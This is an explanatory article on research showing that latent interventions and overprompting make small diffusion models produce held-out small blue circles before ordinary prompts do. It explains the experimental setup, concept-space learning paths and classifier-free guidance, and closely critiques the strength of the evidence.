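# Hidden capabilities that latent interventions reveal in diffusion models before prompts do

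## What is a hidden capability in an image generator?

A hidden capability is an ability that some intervention can elicit from a model but ordinary prompts cannot. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, but no small blue ones. By altering the signal that specifies what to draw, they got partly trained models to produce small blue circles about two thousand training steps before ordinary prompts worked, and in some runs ordinary prompts kept failing. They hypothesize that generative models in general acquire abilities suddenly during training, and that ordinary prompts may fail to elicit them.

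Large image generators often draw things that probably appeared in no training picture, then fail at something that looks no harder. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023), a forerunner of the circle study that shares three of its researchers, gives the example of Stable Diffusion v2.1, a text-to-image model. It produced lizards and goldfish in novel colours but had trouble recolouring a panda, and changed the lighting or the background instead. Okawa and colleagues suspected that the training data lacked pandas in other colours. That is hard to check in a training set of web images, but easy with a few thousand computer-drawn circles, because the experimenter decides which combinations exist. They compare such simplified setups to the mice and fruit flies used in neuroscience, and warn that the findings do not transfer directly to large models.

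### From noise to a picture

The generators in question are diffusion models. The standard recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Training takes a real image $x_0$, picks a noise level $t$ at random, and mixes the image with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, which is just an independent random number for every pixel value:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

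The coefficient $\bar\alpha_t$ runs from nearly 1, where the image is almost intact, to nearly 0, where almost only noise remains. The network receives the mixture and the noise level, and is trained to predict the noise that was added. Its error is the squared distance $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2$ between the true noise and the prediction. Each training step slightly adjusts the network's weights to reduce that error, and the circle study uses the number of steps to mark when events occur during training.

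Generation starts from pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the sampler removes a fraction of that estimate and adds a little fresh noise, and the result goes back into the network at the next lower noise level. The original work repeated this loop a thousand times. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loop as refining a guess at the clean picture, since every noise estimate implies such a guess. Early passes fix the global structure and later ones fill in detail. When the noise is heavy, even a perfect network can only guess the average of all the clean pictures that could be under the noise.

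To let a user choose the picture, a conditional diffusion model takes a description of the image as an extra input. It learns to predict the noise given that description, which narrows the set of pictures it averages over. Text-to-image systems derive the description from words. Instead of a text prompt, Park and colleagues use a conditioning vector, a list of numbers that gives the circle's size and its colour as red, green and blue intensities. The numbers vary a little from image to image, so "red" might be any colour in a small range around (0.8, 0.2, 0.2). The vector doesn't include the circle's position, which is random. Okawa and colleagues explain why numbers are preferable to text here. A language model that turns text into a description may itself fail to keep two concepts apart, and a wrong picture would then be weak evidence about the image network.

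That image network is a U-Net, which reduces the picture to coarser and coarser resolutions and then builds it back up. It consists largely of residual blocks, small stacks of layers that add their output to their input. In the circle study, each block has its own two-layer network that turns the conditioning vector into an internal signal, and together these networks form the embedding module. When the request is for a small blue circle, the embedding module converts the colour and size values into an internal signal, and the U-Net uses that signal and the noisy picture to estimate the noise. Park and colleagues intervened both before the embedding module, by exaggerating those values (overprompting), and after it, by adding and subtracting concept directions in the signal (a linear latent intervention).

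Park and colleagues' models are tiny by current standards. The images measure 32 by 32 pixels, and a standard run takes about twenty minutes on a single graphics processor. They used the model from *Variational Diffusion Models* (Kingma, Salimans and colleagues, 2021), in which training tunes the schedule of noise levels along with the network. They chose it partly because they expected their synthetic images to have different signal-to-noise ratios from natural ones. The code came from an astrophysics project, *Probabilistic reconstruction of Dark Matter fields from biased tracers using diffusion models* (Park, Ono and colleagues, 2023), in which the same kind of model turns noise into a map of dark matter in 250 steps, conditioned on a map of stars.

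Many conditional generators also use classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training a fixed null vector $\phi$ randomly replaces the conditioning vector $h$ (in the circle study, with probability 0.2), so that one network $f$ learns to predict noise both with a description and without. At generation the sampler combines the two predictions:

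$$\hat\epsilon = f(x_t \mid \phi) + w\,\big[f(x_t \mid h) - f(x_t \mid \phi)\big]$$

A weight $w$ of 0 ignores the conditioning vector, and a weight of 1 gives the plain conditional prediction. Lai and colleagues explain that larger weights make the image match the description more closely but usually reduce variety. Guidance multiplies the difference that the conditioning vector makes, so no weight will help if the vector makes no difference.

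### A square with one corner missing

To follow what a model learns, Park and colleagues plot its output in a concept space, a coordinate system with one axis per concept. Formally, they assume an invertible process $\mathcal{G}$ that turns a list of concept values $z$ into an image, and they assume that the concepts vary independently, so that one can change the colour and leave the size alone. For circles drawn by a program this holds more or less by construction. With two concepts and two values of each, the space is a square:

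| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Large | in training | in training |
| Small | in training | held out |

The program drew 2,048 images per class. The training set includes large blue circles and small red circles, but small blue circles are held out. Okawa and colleagues measure the distance between two classes by counting the concepts in which they differ, so the small blue circle is one step from both the large blue circle and the small red one.

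A model's position in the square depends on the images it generates. The researchers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training and generate images from one conditioning vector at each checkpoint. A separately trained classifier then estimates the probability that each image shows blue and the probability that it shows a small circle. The averages of these estimates are the model's coordinates, and successive checkpoints trace a path. If the small-and-blue vector puts the model in the small-and-blue corner, ordinary prompting works. Because the coordinates are averages, a point halfway along the colour axis could mean that half of the circles were blue or that all of them were purple.

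### What counts as having the capability

Park and colleagues define a capability for each concept separately. A model has the capability to alter a concept if, for any class it saw in training, it can produce samples of a class that differs from it in that concept. In the square, altering colour means getting from small red to small blue, and altering size means getting from large blue to small blue. Every other move along an edge ends on a corner in the training set. Both capabilities therefore depend on whether the model can produce small blue samples, so under this definition the two-by-two experiment cannot show a model that has one capability but not the other.

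Park and colleagues point out that the definition does not depend on how the model is prompted, and that a tester need not use the same conditioning information that was used in training. In the 2023 paper, Okawa and colleagues also treated a capability as the ability to alter a concept, but they tested for it by feeding in the new list of values and looking at the image. By that test, a model that fails under ordinary prompting lacks the capability, so a hidden capability would be close to a contradiction in terms.

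If the looser standard allows any intervention, one with enough freedom could supply image content that the model couldn't produce itself, so a claim of hidden capability depends heavily on how limited the interventions are. The standard also makes it hard to show that a capability is absent, since a tester who has tried three methods has not ruled out a fourth.

It is easy to run together three claims about the same checkpoint:

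- The ordinary conditioning vector for a small blue circle yields a small blue circle.
- Some alteration of that vector, or of the embedded signal, yields one.
- A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activations, can read "blue" and "small" from them.

A model clearly has a capability if the ordinary conditioning vector produces the right image, and the capability is hidden if only an altered signal does. Finding a concept with a probe is much weaker evidence than either result, because a network can contain information that doesn't affect its output. The conditioning vector contains the colour as plain numbers, and the embedding module passes a transformed version of them to every block, so a probe would very likely find blue in the activations of a model that draws only red circles. It would probably find blue in an untrained network too.

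Park and colleagues cite earlier work that found linear representations of depth, and of the distinction between object and background, inside image diffusion models. They take it as support for the view that such models recover the concepts behind their data. That view may be right, but the earlier work is weak evidence that a model can generate a combination absent from its training data. Park and colleagues measure accuracy with what they call "classifier probes", a somewhat confusing name because these classifiers look at finished images. The study's accuracies therefore describe the images the models generated, under ordinary prompting or under an intervention, and not what one could read from the activations.

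### Competence and performance

The study takes its terms for the gap from cognitive science. Competence is having a capability and performance is using it in a concrete situation, a distinction for which Park and colleagues cite the linguist Noam Chomsky. Their example is a bilingual person who generally talks in her primary language. Someone who overheard only those conversations would have no sign that she knew the other language. Gauging how well she speaks it requires a situation that calls for it. Park, Okawa and colleagues make the same distinction in *Capability v.s. Behavior in Compositional Generalization*, the title under which the NeurIPS conference listed the work, where they call the underlying ability "capability" and its execution "behaviour".

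Park and colleagues draw a parallel with language models, which did poorly on several tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks. Later work reported large gains once the prompts led the models to write out intermediate reasoning. Park and colleagues conclude that the models could already do the tasks and that the earlier prompts had failed to elicit this ability.

Both comparisons make the interventions look like somewhat better evidence of a capability than they are. The bilingual speaker needs only an ordinary question in her second language, and a prompt for intermediate reasoning is just a different text. Overprompting is reasonably close to these cases because it supplies another conditioning vector through the usual input, but changing the embedded signal is less close. If a neurologist used an electrode to get a few foreign words out of a patient, we would need more argument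 before concluding that the patient knew the language. The timing also differs, since the bilingual speaker has already learned her second language, whereas the circle models are still in training when the interventions first succeed, and in some runs the ordinary prompt later works equally well.

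## What does the model produce under ordinary prompts as it trains?

For part of its training, a circle model often draws a small red circle when it receives the conditioning vector for a small blue one. Later the colour begins to change, and in some runs the circles end up blue. How long this takes depends a lot on how different the two colours are in the training pictures.

### The circles and the training runs

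Park and colleagues wrote a drawing program that can vary six properties of a picture: shape, horizontal position, vertical position, colour, size and background colour. In the main experiment the shape is always a circle. Four of the five researchers later repeated the experiment with two new colleagues in *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2024), which gives some details that the original lacks. A large circle's diameter is 70% of the picture's width (about 22 pixels), and a small one's is 30% (about 10 pixels). The background colour varies at random, and the program adds some noise so that the pictures aren't too uniform. The three training classes together contain 6,144 pictures.

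Park and colleagues give each class a two-digit label, but the digits change meaning partway through the paper. In the description of the setup, 01 is large blue and 10 is small red. The results swap these two labels, which matches how Yang and colleagues use them.

The batch size and the number of denoising steps come from Yang and colleagues, who otherwise mostly followed the original recipe.

| Part | Setting |
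|---|---|
| Image network | U-Net with 64, 128 and 256 channels at its three resolutions, two residual blocks per resolution |
| Embedding module | a two-layer network with 256 hidden units for each residual block |
| Weight updates | AdamW, a standard optimizer, with learning rate 0.001 and weight decay 0.01 |
| Batch size | 128 pictures per gradient step |
| Training length | 20,000 gradient steps |
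| Generation | 100 denoising steps |

The U-Net also has a self-attention layer at its lowest resolution, which lets distant parts of the picture influence each other. Over 20,000 steps, the network processes about 2.6 million noisy pictures, so each training picture comes up roughly 400 times, with fresh noise each time. For classifier-free guidance, Park and colleagues sometimes replace the conditioning vector during training with a vector filled with −1. They didn't use the usual zeros because they found them too close to colour values that the model could treat as real input.

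They also tried batch sizes from 32 to 256, networks with 64 to 512 channels per layer and 100 to 400 denoising steps, among other changes, and saw no qualitative difference. The results are therefore less likely to depend on one particular configuration, although all of these are variations on the same small model.

### How the classifier scores a picture

The classifier is also a U-Net, followed by a pooling layer and a small classification layer for each concept. Park and colleagues trained it for 10,000 steps on 4,096 drawn pictures per class. They spread the colours and sizes as widely as they could without letting the classes overlap. The classifier made no mistakes on a separate test set of drawn pictures.

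For each point on an averaged path in concept space, Park and colleagues average the classifier's estimates over 160 pictures, 32 from each of five training runs. The runs use different random seeds, the numbers that determine which training pictures the program draws and the network's starting weights.

The classifier is perfectly accurate on drawn circles, but it may be less reliable on pictures from a half-trained model. It has to divide its probability between red and blue even if the circle is purple or the picture has no recognizable circle. The earliest part of a path therefore probably means little, since the model has barely learned to draw by then. Later parts are more reliable because the pictures look more like the classifier's training images.

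### Concept signal

Park and colleagues can make the model slower or faster to learn colour by changing how much colour matters in the training pictures. They define the concept signal of a concept $z_i$ as

$$\sigma_i := \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{G}(z)}{\partial z_i}\right|$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is the process that turns the concept values $z$ into an image. The signal measures how strongly the image changes when the value of that one concept changes. The training loss is a squared error, so a network that ignores a concept with a weak signal pays only a small penalty for it.

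To adjust the colour signal, the researchers move the average red and the average blue closer together or further apart:

| Colour signal | Average red | Average blue |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) |
| Weak | (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) |

The weak colours are a greyish red and a greyish blue. They differ by 0.2 in the red and blue channels, a quarter of the difference between the strong colours.

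Individual circles vary around these averages, and the researchers shrink that variation in the same proportion as the gap. In their example with red at (0.8, 0.2, 0.2), each intensity can differ from its average by up to 0.1. If the weak colours varied that much too, a "red" circle and a "blue" circle could both be grey, at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The training set would then contain small grey circles, and the model might produce small blue ones by extrapolating only slightly from its training data.

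The formula works better here if colour is a single variable that is 0 for red and 1 for blue, because the step from 0 to 1 then changes the pixels more when the colours are further apart. Park and colleagues seem to intend this, since they plot learning speed against the pixel difference between classes. Taken literally, the formula doesn't quite describe this manipulation, because the conditioning vector already contains the colour intensities, and raising one of them by 0.1 changes the circle's pixels by 0.1 whether the contrast is strong or weak.

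Size can easily have a stronger signal than colour. With the diameters Yang and colleagues give, a large circle covers about 390 of the picture's 1,024 pixels and a small one about 70. Enlarging a small circle turns about 320 background pixels into circle pixels. Changing its colour affects only the 70 pixels it already covers, and with the weak colours, each of those pixels changes by just 0.2 in two of the three channels.

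Park and colleagues measured learning speed as the inverse of the number of gradient steps a model needs to reach 80% accuracy on the held-out combination. For both colour and size, models learned faster when the signal was stronger.

### Small but red, and then a turn

If size has the stronger signal, a model given the ordinary conditioning vector for a small blue circle gets the size right first, and its path in concept space moves toward the small red corner. If colour has the stronger signal, the path moves toward the large blue corner. Park and colleagues call this concept memorization. The model's pictures of an unseen combination resemble the training class that matches the request on the concept with the stronger signal.

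The measurements show that the model falls back on a familiar combination of colour and size. They don't show that it copies particular training pictures, though the name could suggest this. The mistake is understandable because every small circle in the training set was red. A network that had learned what the size value does but made little use of the colour values would draw small red circles.

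The order also appears in the training classes. When the colour signal was weak, the model learned the right size for large circles first and the right colour afterwards. The loss directly penalizes the wrong colour for large blue circles, because the training set contains pictures of them. There are no small blue circles in the training set, so the model can only get their colour right by applying what it has learned about colour from the large circles.

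Eventually the path bends away from the small red corner and heads for small blue, which Park and colleagues call a sudden turn. In the setting they study most closely, the colour signal is fairly weak, and the ordinary value for blue appears to be the greyish (0.4, 0.4, 0.6). The turn there comes at around 6,000 gradient steps, which is also when their interventions start to produce small blue circles. Just after the turn, the ordinary conditioning vector still produces incorrect pictures.

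In some of the five runs, ordinary prompting then reaches about 100% accuracy after roughly 8,000 steps, by which point training has used each picture about 170 times. The other runs do not reach that accuracy. All five use the same architecture and settings but different seeds, so the difference must come from chance, for example in the initial weights or in the exact pictures that the program drew.

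Five runs are far too few to estimate how often ordinary prompting fails. Park and colleagues state that they ran no significance tests because most of their conclusions were qualitative, but they report a large standard deviation across seeds for ordinary prompting. An average curve would be misleading because an average accuracy of 60% could come from three runs that work perfectly and two that don't work at all.

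When size has a much stronger signal than colour, the path goes almost all the way to the small red corner before it turns, and the model takes longer to produce small blue circles. Park and colleagues point out that someone who stopped training a text-to-image model early might see the same thing. A prompt for an unseen combination would produce the nearest familiar one, and they could easily conclude that the model couldn't do any better.

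### How sudden is the turn?

The path shows where the model's output is in concept space, but not how many training steps each stretch took, so a sharp bend need not mean that anything changed quickly. If a model learned size completely before it began to learn colour, its path would run along one side of the square and then turn a right-angled corner onto another, however slowly the colour changed.

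The bend is therefore good evidence that the model learned the two concepts at different times, but on its own it is weak evidence that the model could already draw small blue circles at that point. The case for a hidden capability depends on the finding that the interventions begin to work at about the same step as the bend.

Yang and colleagues measured how far the model's output moves through concept space per training step and found that this speed falls roughly exponentially during training. The turn therefore looks more like a change of direction than a burst of learning. However, they averaged over five runs, which can smooth out a brief burst if the runs turn at different steps. Park and colleagues also plotted the paths of four seeds individually and report that they are consistent with one another, so the turn itself is unlikely to be a product of averaging.

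The bend was also temporary when Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment. They varied the difference between red and blue from 0.2 to 0.7 and reported that the output eventually converged on small blue circles. The original team reported each seed separately, and some of those runs failed. Yang and colleagues reported an average, so it is hard to tell whether their models behaved differently.

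### Why loss and accuracy do not show the turn

Researchers usually monitor training through the loss. Park and colleagues plotted the training loss and the validation loss, which uses pictures kept out of training. Both cover only the three training classes, which don't include the held-out combination, small blue circles. The loss can therefore fall smoothly whether the model's pictures of small blue circles become correct or stay wrong.

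Accuracy on the held-out combination does cover the relevant pictures. The trouble is that it merges two measurements into one. In the earlier study, Okawa and colleagues multiplied the classifier's probabilities for the separate concepts to get a single score. Some invented numbers show what such a score leaves out:

| What the model draws for "small blue" | Probability of small | Probability of blue | Product |
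|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly large red circles | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Mostly small red circles | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |
| Small circles, just after the turn | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

Between the first row and the second, the model learns to draw the right size, but its score hardly changes. A model that drew large blue circles would also score 0.0475, although it would be at the opposite corner of the square. At the turn, the score is still low and only beginning to rise. Someone who saw only this curve would probably date the change later, to the point where the curve gets steep.

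Park and colleagues compared the loss, the accuracy and the path through concept space for one of their runs. They report that neither the loss nor the accuracy shows when the model becomes able to vary colour and size independently, but they could see the path leave concept memorization.

Yang and colleagues calculated another single number that does show the detour, the squared distance between the model's position in concept space and the correct corner. For small blue circles, this error fell, rose and then fell again. It rose even while the model was getting better at drawing its training pictures. This can happen because, by this measure, a model that has learned one of the two concepts can do worse than one that has learned neither. A model at the centre of the square, with a probability of 0.5 for each concept, is at a squared distance of 0.5 from the small blue corner. A model that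 reliably draws small red circles is at a squared distance of 1, even though it has learned to control size.

### Adding a third concept

Park and colleagues also trained models with background colour as a third concept, which turns the square into a cube with eight corners. The training set had a base class and three others that each differed from it in one concept. The researchers tested three of the four remaining combinations. Two differed from the base class in two concepts, so they were one step from the nearest training class. The third differed in all three and was two steps away.

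In one setting, where the circle's colour had the strongest signal, ordinary prompting eventually worked, but it took longest for the combination that differed in all three concepts. Another held-out combination first followed the path of a training class that shared its values for the two concepts with the stronger signals, then suddenly curved away. In the two-concept experiment, too, the model kept producing the wrong value longest for the concept with the weaker signal.

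Ordinary prompting also failed in a second setting, where size had the strongest signal. Two of the held-out combinations had not reached their corners when training ended at 80,000 gradient steps, four times the standard length. One of them was only one step away from the training set, so distance alone does not explain the failure. Longer training evidently does not guarantee that ordinary prompts will start to work, though an even longer run might have succeeded.

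The paths for these two combinations nevertheless turned sharply as the model learned background colour. Park and colleagues infer that the model had already acquired the capability to apply the background to new combinations. Successful interventions support this inference in the two-concept experiment, but for this run the researchers report only the paths. The turns show that the backgrounds had started to change in the right direction, but a model that could never get any further, whatever the intervention, might produce the same kind of path.

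## How do interventions produce the unseen combination earlier?

Evidence of a hidden capability in the two-concept models comes from interventions as well as from the shape of a path. Park and colleagues took checkpoints from five training runs and tried to get small blue circles from them by overprompting and by the linear latent intervention. Both methods worked in all five runs, and neither changes the model's weights.

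### Overprompting

In overprompting the size value stays at "small" and the colour value moves further away from red than the wanted blue. Park and colleagues used five colour vectors, the first of which is the ordinary one:

| Colour vector (red, green, blue) | Distance from mid-grey, relative to ordinary blue |
|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) | 1 |
| (0.35, 0.35, 0.65) | 1.5 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.75) | 2.5 |
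| (0.15, 0.15, 0.85) | 3.5 |
| (0.05, 0.05, 0.95) | 4.5 |

They report the best joint accuracy that any of the five achieves, where joint accuracy means getting both the size and the colour right.

The list doesn't quite match its description. Park and colleagues write that they extrapolate along the difference between the average blue and the average red. With red at (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and blue at (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), that difference is (−0.2, 0, 0.2), so green should stay at 0.4. One step beyond ordinary blue would be (0.2, 0.4, 0.8), but their example is (0.2, 0.2, 0.8), and every exaggerated vector on the list lowers green too. The listed vectors lie on a line from mid-grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), through ordinary blue, so each one is a purer blue than the last. Anyone who repeats the experiment from the description alone would test sky blues instead, though this probably makes little difference to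 the result.

All four exaggerated colours are also absent from the training data. The variation between individual circles shrinks along with the contrast, so it should be about 0.03 either side of the average here. The blue channel of the training circles would then run from roughly 0.57 to 0.63, so even 0.65 is outside the range.

Taken literally, (0.05, 0.05, 0.95) specifies a much more vivid circle than any in the training set. The classifier only distinguishes red from blue, so a vivid blue circle and a greyish blue one both count as correct. Success under overprompting therefore means that the model drew a small circle that the classifier labels blue, even if its shade differs from the one the ordinary vector specifies.

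### The linear latent intervention

The second protocol leaves the conditioning vector as it is and edits its embedding, $h$. The new signal is

$$h' = h + \alpha\,h_{\text{blue}} - \beta\,h_{\text{large}}$$

where $h_{\text{blue}}$ is the part of $h$ that lies along a "blue" direction and $h_{\text{large}}$ is the part along a "large" direction. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control how much blue to add and how much large to take away. The steps are:

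1. Embed the ordinary conditioning vector, apparently the one for a small blue circle, to get $h$.
2. Embed a vector with the colour (0.05, 0.05, 0.95). The result serves as the blue direction.
3. Project $h$ onto the blue direction to get $h_{\text{blue}}$.
4. Embed a vector with the size value 0.7, the diameter of a large circle as a fraction of the picture's width, and project $h$ onto the result to get $h_{\text{large}}$.
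5. Compute $h'$ and generate the picture with $h'$ in place of $h$.

The projection of $h$ onto a direction is $(h \cdot u)\,u$, where $u$ is the direction scaled to length 1. The dot product $h \cdot u$, found by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results, is how far $h$ extends along $u$.

An invented case with two dimensions shows the arithmetic. Let $h = (1, 3)$, let the unit blue direction be $(0.6, 0.8)$, and let the unit large direction be $(1, 0)$. The dot product with blue is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 3 = 3$, so

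$$h_{\text{blue}} = 3 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4)$$

The dot product with large is 1, so $h_{\text{large}} = (1, 0)$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$,

$$h' = (1, 3) + (1.8, 2.4) - (0.5, 0) = (2.3, 5.4)$$

The signal's extent along the blue direction has risen from 3 to 5.7, as intended, but its extent along the large direction has also risen, from 1 to 2.3. The two directions overlap, so adding blue also added 1.8 units of large, and the subtraction removed only 0.5. Setting $\beta$ to 1 would still leave 1.8 units of large.

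In the real embeddings, too, a stronger push towards blue could easily make the circle larger, because every blue circle in the training set was large. That would explain why the formula subtracts "large" even though, in these runs, the ordinary prompt gets the size right while the colour is still wrong.

Park and colleagues construct the directions in a way that makes some overlap likely. Their blue direction is the complete embedding of one very blue vector, so it also contains whatever all embeddings have in common, plus the effect of the size value that went in with the colour, which they don't report. Subtracting the embedding of a red vector of the same size would have cancelled most of that. Adding their blue direction may therefore also strengthen the whole signal a little.

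The intervention works by projection, so it can only rescale components that $h$ already has. If $h$ had no component along the blue direction, $\alpha$ would have no effect. Ignoring the overlap, $\alpha = 1$ doubles the blue component, $\alpha = 4$ makes it five times as large, and $\beta = 1$ removes the large component entirely.

Park and colleagues tried 0.1, 1, 2 and 4 for $\alpha$ and 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for $\beta$, which makes sixteen combinations. They write the formula for a single $h$, although each residual block has its own embedding network. Presumably they apply the same edit in every block, using directions from that block's network at that checkpoint.

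### When the interventions start to work

| Protocol | Settings tried | Starts to work | Runs in which it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | 1 | about 8,000 steps | some of five |
| Overprompting | 5 | about 6,000 steps | all five |
| Linear latent intervention | 16 | about 6,000 steps | all five |

Both interventions start to work at about the same training step whatever the seed, and their results have a small standard deviation across seeds, unlike those of ordinary prompting. Before that step, neither intervention reliably produces small blue circles in any run, at any setting tried.

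In *Hidden Learning Dynamics of Capability before Behavior in Diffusion Models*, a workshop version of the study, Park, Okawa and colleagues describe the capability as arriving "long before" the behaviour. The gap of two thousand steps is a tenth of the training run, or about two minutes on the graphics processor they used, so whether it is long depends on the comparison. The runs where ordinary prompting kept failing support the phrase better, because in those the gap lasted until training ended.

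The interventions start to work at roughly the same step as the turn. Park and colleagues claim in their discussion that the different protocols succeed at precisely the same time, but in their results section they write "approximately". The second wording is safer because they tested only saved checkpoints, so the timing can't be finer than the spacing between them. They also give no formula for locating the turn on a path. They did mark the point of 50% capability on the paths of four seeds and several colour contrasts, and found a consistent pattern.

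The two protocols aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Both depend on how a given checkpoint embeds a very vivid blue, since the blue direction in the latent intervention comes from embedding (0.05, 0.05, 0.95), the strongest of the overprompts. If the embedding module were linear, exaggerating blue before it would have the same effect as adding a suitable blue direction after it. The module has two layers with a nonlinear step, so the protocols do differ. A third method, replacing the checkpoint's embedding module with the one from the end of training, worked at about the same time for some seeds but not for others.

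### Several tries against one

At each checkpoint, ordinary prompting is scored on one vector, while overprompting is scored on the best of five, including the ordinary one. Apart from sampling noise, the overprompting curve therefore can't fall below the ordinary one, so its advantage means very little unless we consider how large it is and when it appears.

If Park and colleagues again generated 32 pictures per run, an accuracy of 50% would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. If all five vectors were equally good, luck would make the best of them look about 10 points better than it really was. With sixteen vectors, the difference would be about 16 points. Luck could therefore make a steep curve start slightly earlier, but it can't turn a run that fails under ordinary prompts into one that reliably produces small blue circles.

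Park and colleagues tried sixteen combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ but don't explain how they chose the values behind the published curve. They may have used one pair for all seeds and checkpoints, or picked the best pair each time, as they did with the colours. A fixed pair would be stronger evidence, because the same settings would have worked in five separately trained models. Choosing the settings on two or three seeds and testing them on the rest would have shown whether they carry over to other models, with almost no extra work.

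Extra tries don't explain why the interventions fail before the turn. A checkpoint from step 3,000 gets the same five colours as one from step 6,000 and, on the most generous reading of the method, the same sixteen latent edits. If the sweep were wide enough to produce a small blue circle by accident, it should do so at the earlier checkpoint too. Something in the model must have changed between those steps, even if the reported accuracy is slightly exaggerated.

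It is harder to tell whether the change was abrupt. Suppose that the model's response to the blue value grew slowly throughout training. A vector four and a half times as far from grey would then change the output from "red" to "blue" well before the ordinary vector did, and an even stronger one would do so earlier still. In that case, 6,000 steps would only be the point in training where the strongest settings in the sweep became strong enough. Overprompting could not go far beyond 0.95 without using impossible colours, because colour intensities stop at 1, but the sweep could have included a larger $\alpha$.

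The five overprompts could help distinguish a sudden change from a slow one. If the response grew slowly, (0.05, 0.05, 0.95) should start to work first and the milder vectors should follow in order, whereas if it appeared suddenly, all five should start to work at about the same time. Park and colleagues must have had these five curves, since they took the maximum over them, but they published only the maximum.

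Five seeds give only limited evidence that the interventions work *consistently* across training runs. If they worked for only 55% of seeds, five successes in a row would still happen about one time in twenty, so it remains quite uncertain how often training produces a model on which they work. The gap within each run is well established and hardly needs a significance test, because the model almost always fails with one vector and almost always succeeds with the other.

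Both protocols also require the tester to know which concept to adjust. Park and colleagues knew that the missing concept was blue and had a numerical value for it. Tests of another method also assume some prior knowledge. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) presents a way to get unseen combinations from a trained diffusion model without changing its weights. It extracts simple local descriptions of the images to which the model assigns high probability, multiplies them so that a picture has to fit all of them, and uses the product to guide generation. The method finds these descriptions for each request instead of relying on a fixed library, but the tests still assume that the basic factors are known and only their combination is new.

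### Turning up the guidance

Classifier-free guidance amplifies the effect of the whole conditioning vector, so it provides a check that doesn't single out blue. Park and colleagues reasoned that if the model can't combine "small" with "blue" before the turn, no guidance weight should make it produce small blue circles then. If the ability grew gradually, they expected the sharp turn to disappear as the weight increased.

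The turn remained at every guidance weight the researchers tried, and they thought it was perhaps even more pronounced than without guidance. Guidance improved the pictures of the held-out combination only after the turn. They conclude that a model has to acquire the ability before guidance can strengthen its expression.

The result fits a sudden change, but it would also fit a fairly gradual one. Consider an early pass of generation, when the picture is nearly all noise. Put colour on a scale from 0 for red to 1 for blue. Two of the three training classes are red, so without a conditioning vector the model's best guess is about 0.33. Now suppose that with the small-and-blue vector its guess is still 0.2, because it strongly associates small circles with red. A guidance weight of 3 gives

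$$0.33 + 3 \times (0.2 - 0.33) = -0.06$$

which is slightly redder than red. If further training raises the conditional guess to 0.5, the same weight gives

$$0.33 + 3 \times (0.5 - 0.33) = 0.84$$

A moderate rise from 0.2 to 0.5 becomes a jump across the whole scale. Until the conditional guess passes 0.33, a higher weight makes the circle redder.

Real noise predictions are more complicated than one colour number, and once a small circle is visible, the prediction without a conditioning vector will probably be red too. Still, the example shows how guidance could fail before the turn and sharpen it without any sudden change in the model, which might explain why the turn was more pronounced. The experiment does rule out the possibility that the ordinary prompt fails only because the model follows the conditioning vector too weakly overall, because a higher weight should then have helped before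 the turn.

### When the prompts leave out the colour

In the main experiment the conditioning vector always specifies both concepts, but captions of real photographs rarely do. People seldom write "red strawberry", because strawberries are usually red. Park and colleagues show a text-to-image model drawing a red strawberry when prompted for a yellow one. They built a small version of this problem with colour and shape as the two concepts. They trained on 1,000 images each of red circles, blue circles and red triangles, and held out blue triangles. They masked the word "red" in a chosen share of the prompts for red triangles, but left the test prompts for blue triangles unmasked.

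Masking more prompts made the models take longer to reach 80% accuracy on blue triangles. The triangles came out blue with no masking, purple with partial masking, and red with all the prompts masked. A model trained to produce only red triangles from the word "triangle" can reduce its error by treating red as part of what a triangle is.

Park and colleagues describe the drift with a simple formula. Let $z_1$ be the colour coordinate (1 for blue), $z_2$ the shape coordinate (1 for triangle), and $m$ the percentage of masked prompts. The model's position in concept space moves downhill on

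$$L(z_1, z_2) = \big((1 - s\,m) - z_1\big)^2 + (1 - z_2)^2$$

with $s = 0.01$. The lowest point is at $z_2 = 1$ and $z_1 = 1 - 0.01m$, so the shape always ends up right and the colour slides from blue to red in proportion to the masking. This $L$ isn't the training loss. It is a curve that they designed to resemble the observed paths, and they put in the proportional shift as an assumption.

They then fixed the masking at 50% and compared ordinary prompting with overprompting in five runs. Accuracy reached 100% after about 1,000 gradient steps with overprompting, while three of the five runs were still failing after 2,000 steps with ordinary prompts. The formula would put all of these models at $z_1 = 0.5$, halfway between red and blue, so it misses the difference between the runs. It may describe an average that few individual models resemble.

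These step counts aren't directly comparable with the 6,000 and 8,000 of the circle experiment, because the concepts and training pictures differ. The three runs that failed within 2,000 steps might also have succeeded later, since that is a tenth of the standard training length and the small blue circles needed four times as long under ordinary prompts. Park and colleagues report no latent intervention for the masked models and don't relate the onset of overprompting to a turn in the models' paths, so these runs add no evidence that overprompting fails before a turn. They do repeat the finding that it works earlier than ordinary prompts, by at least a thousand steps in three models.

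## Why do ordinary prompts lag behind?

Park and colleagues explain the lag by dividing learning into two phases. In the first, which ends at the turn, the model learns to vary colour and size independently. In the second, it learns to connect the ordinary conditioning vector to the internal signals that control colour and size. Between about 6,000 and 8,000 steps, the network could already draw small blue circles, but on this account the ordinary values for "small" and "blue" did not yet produce the right signal. The interventions would work early because they get closer to it.

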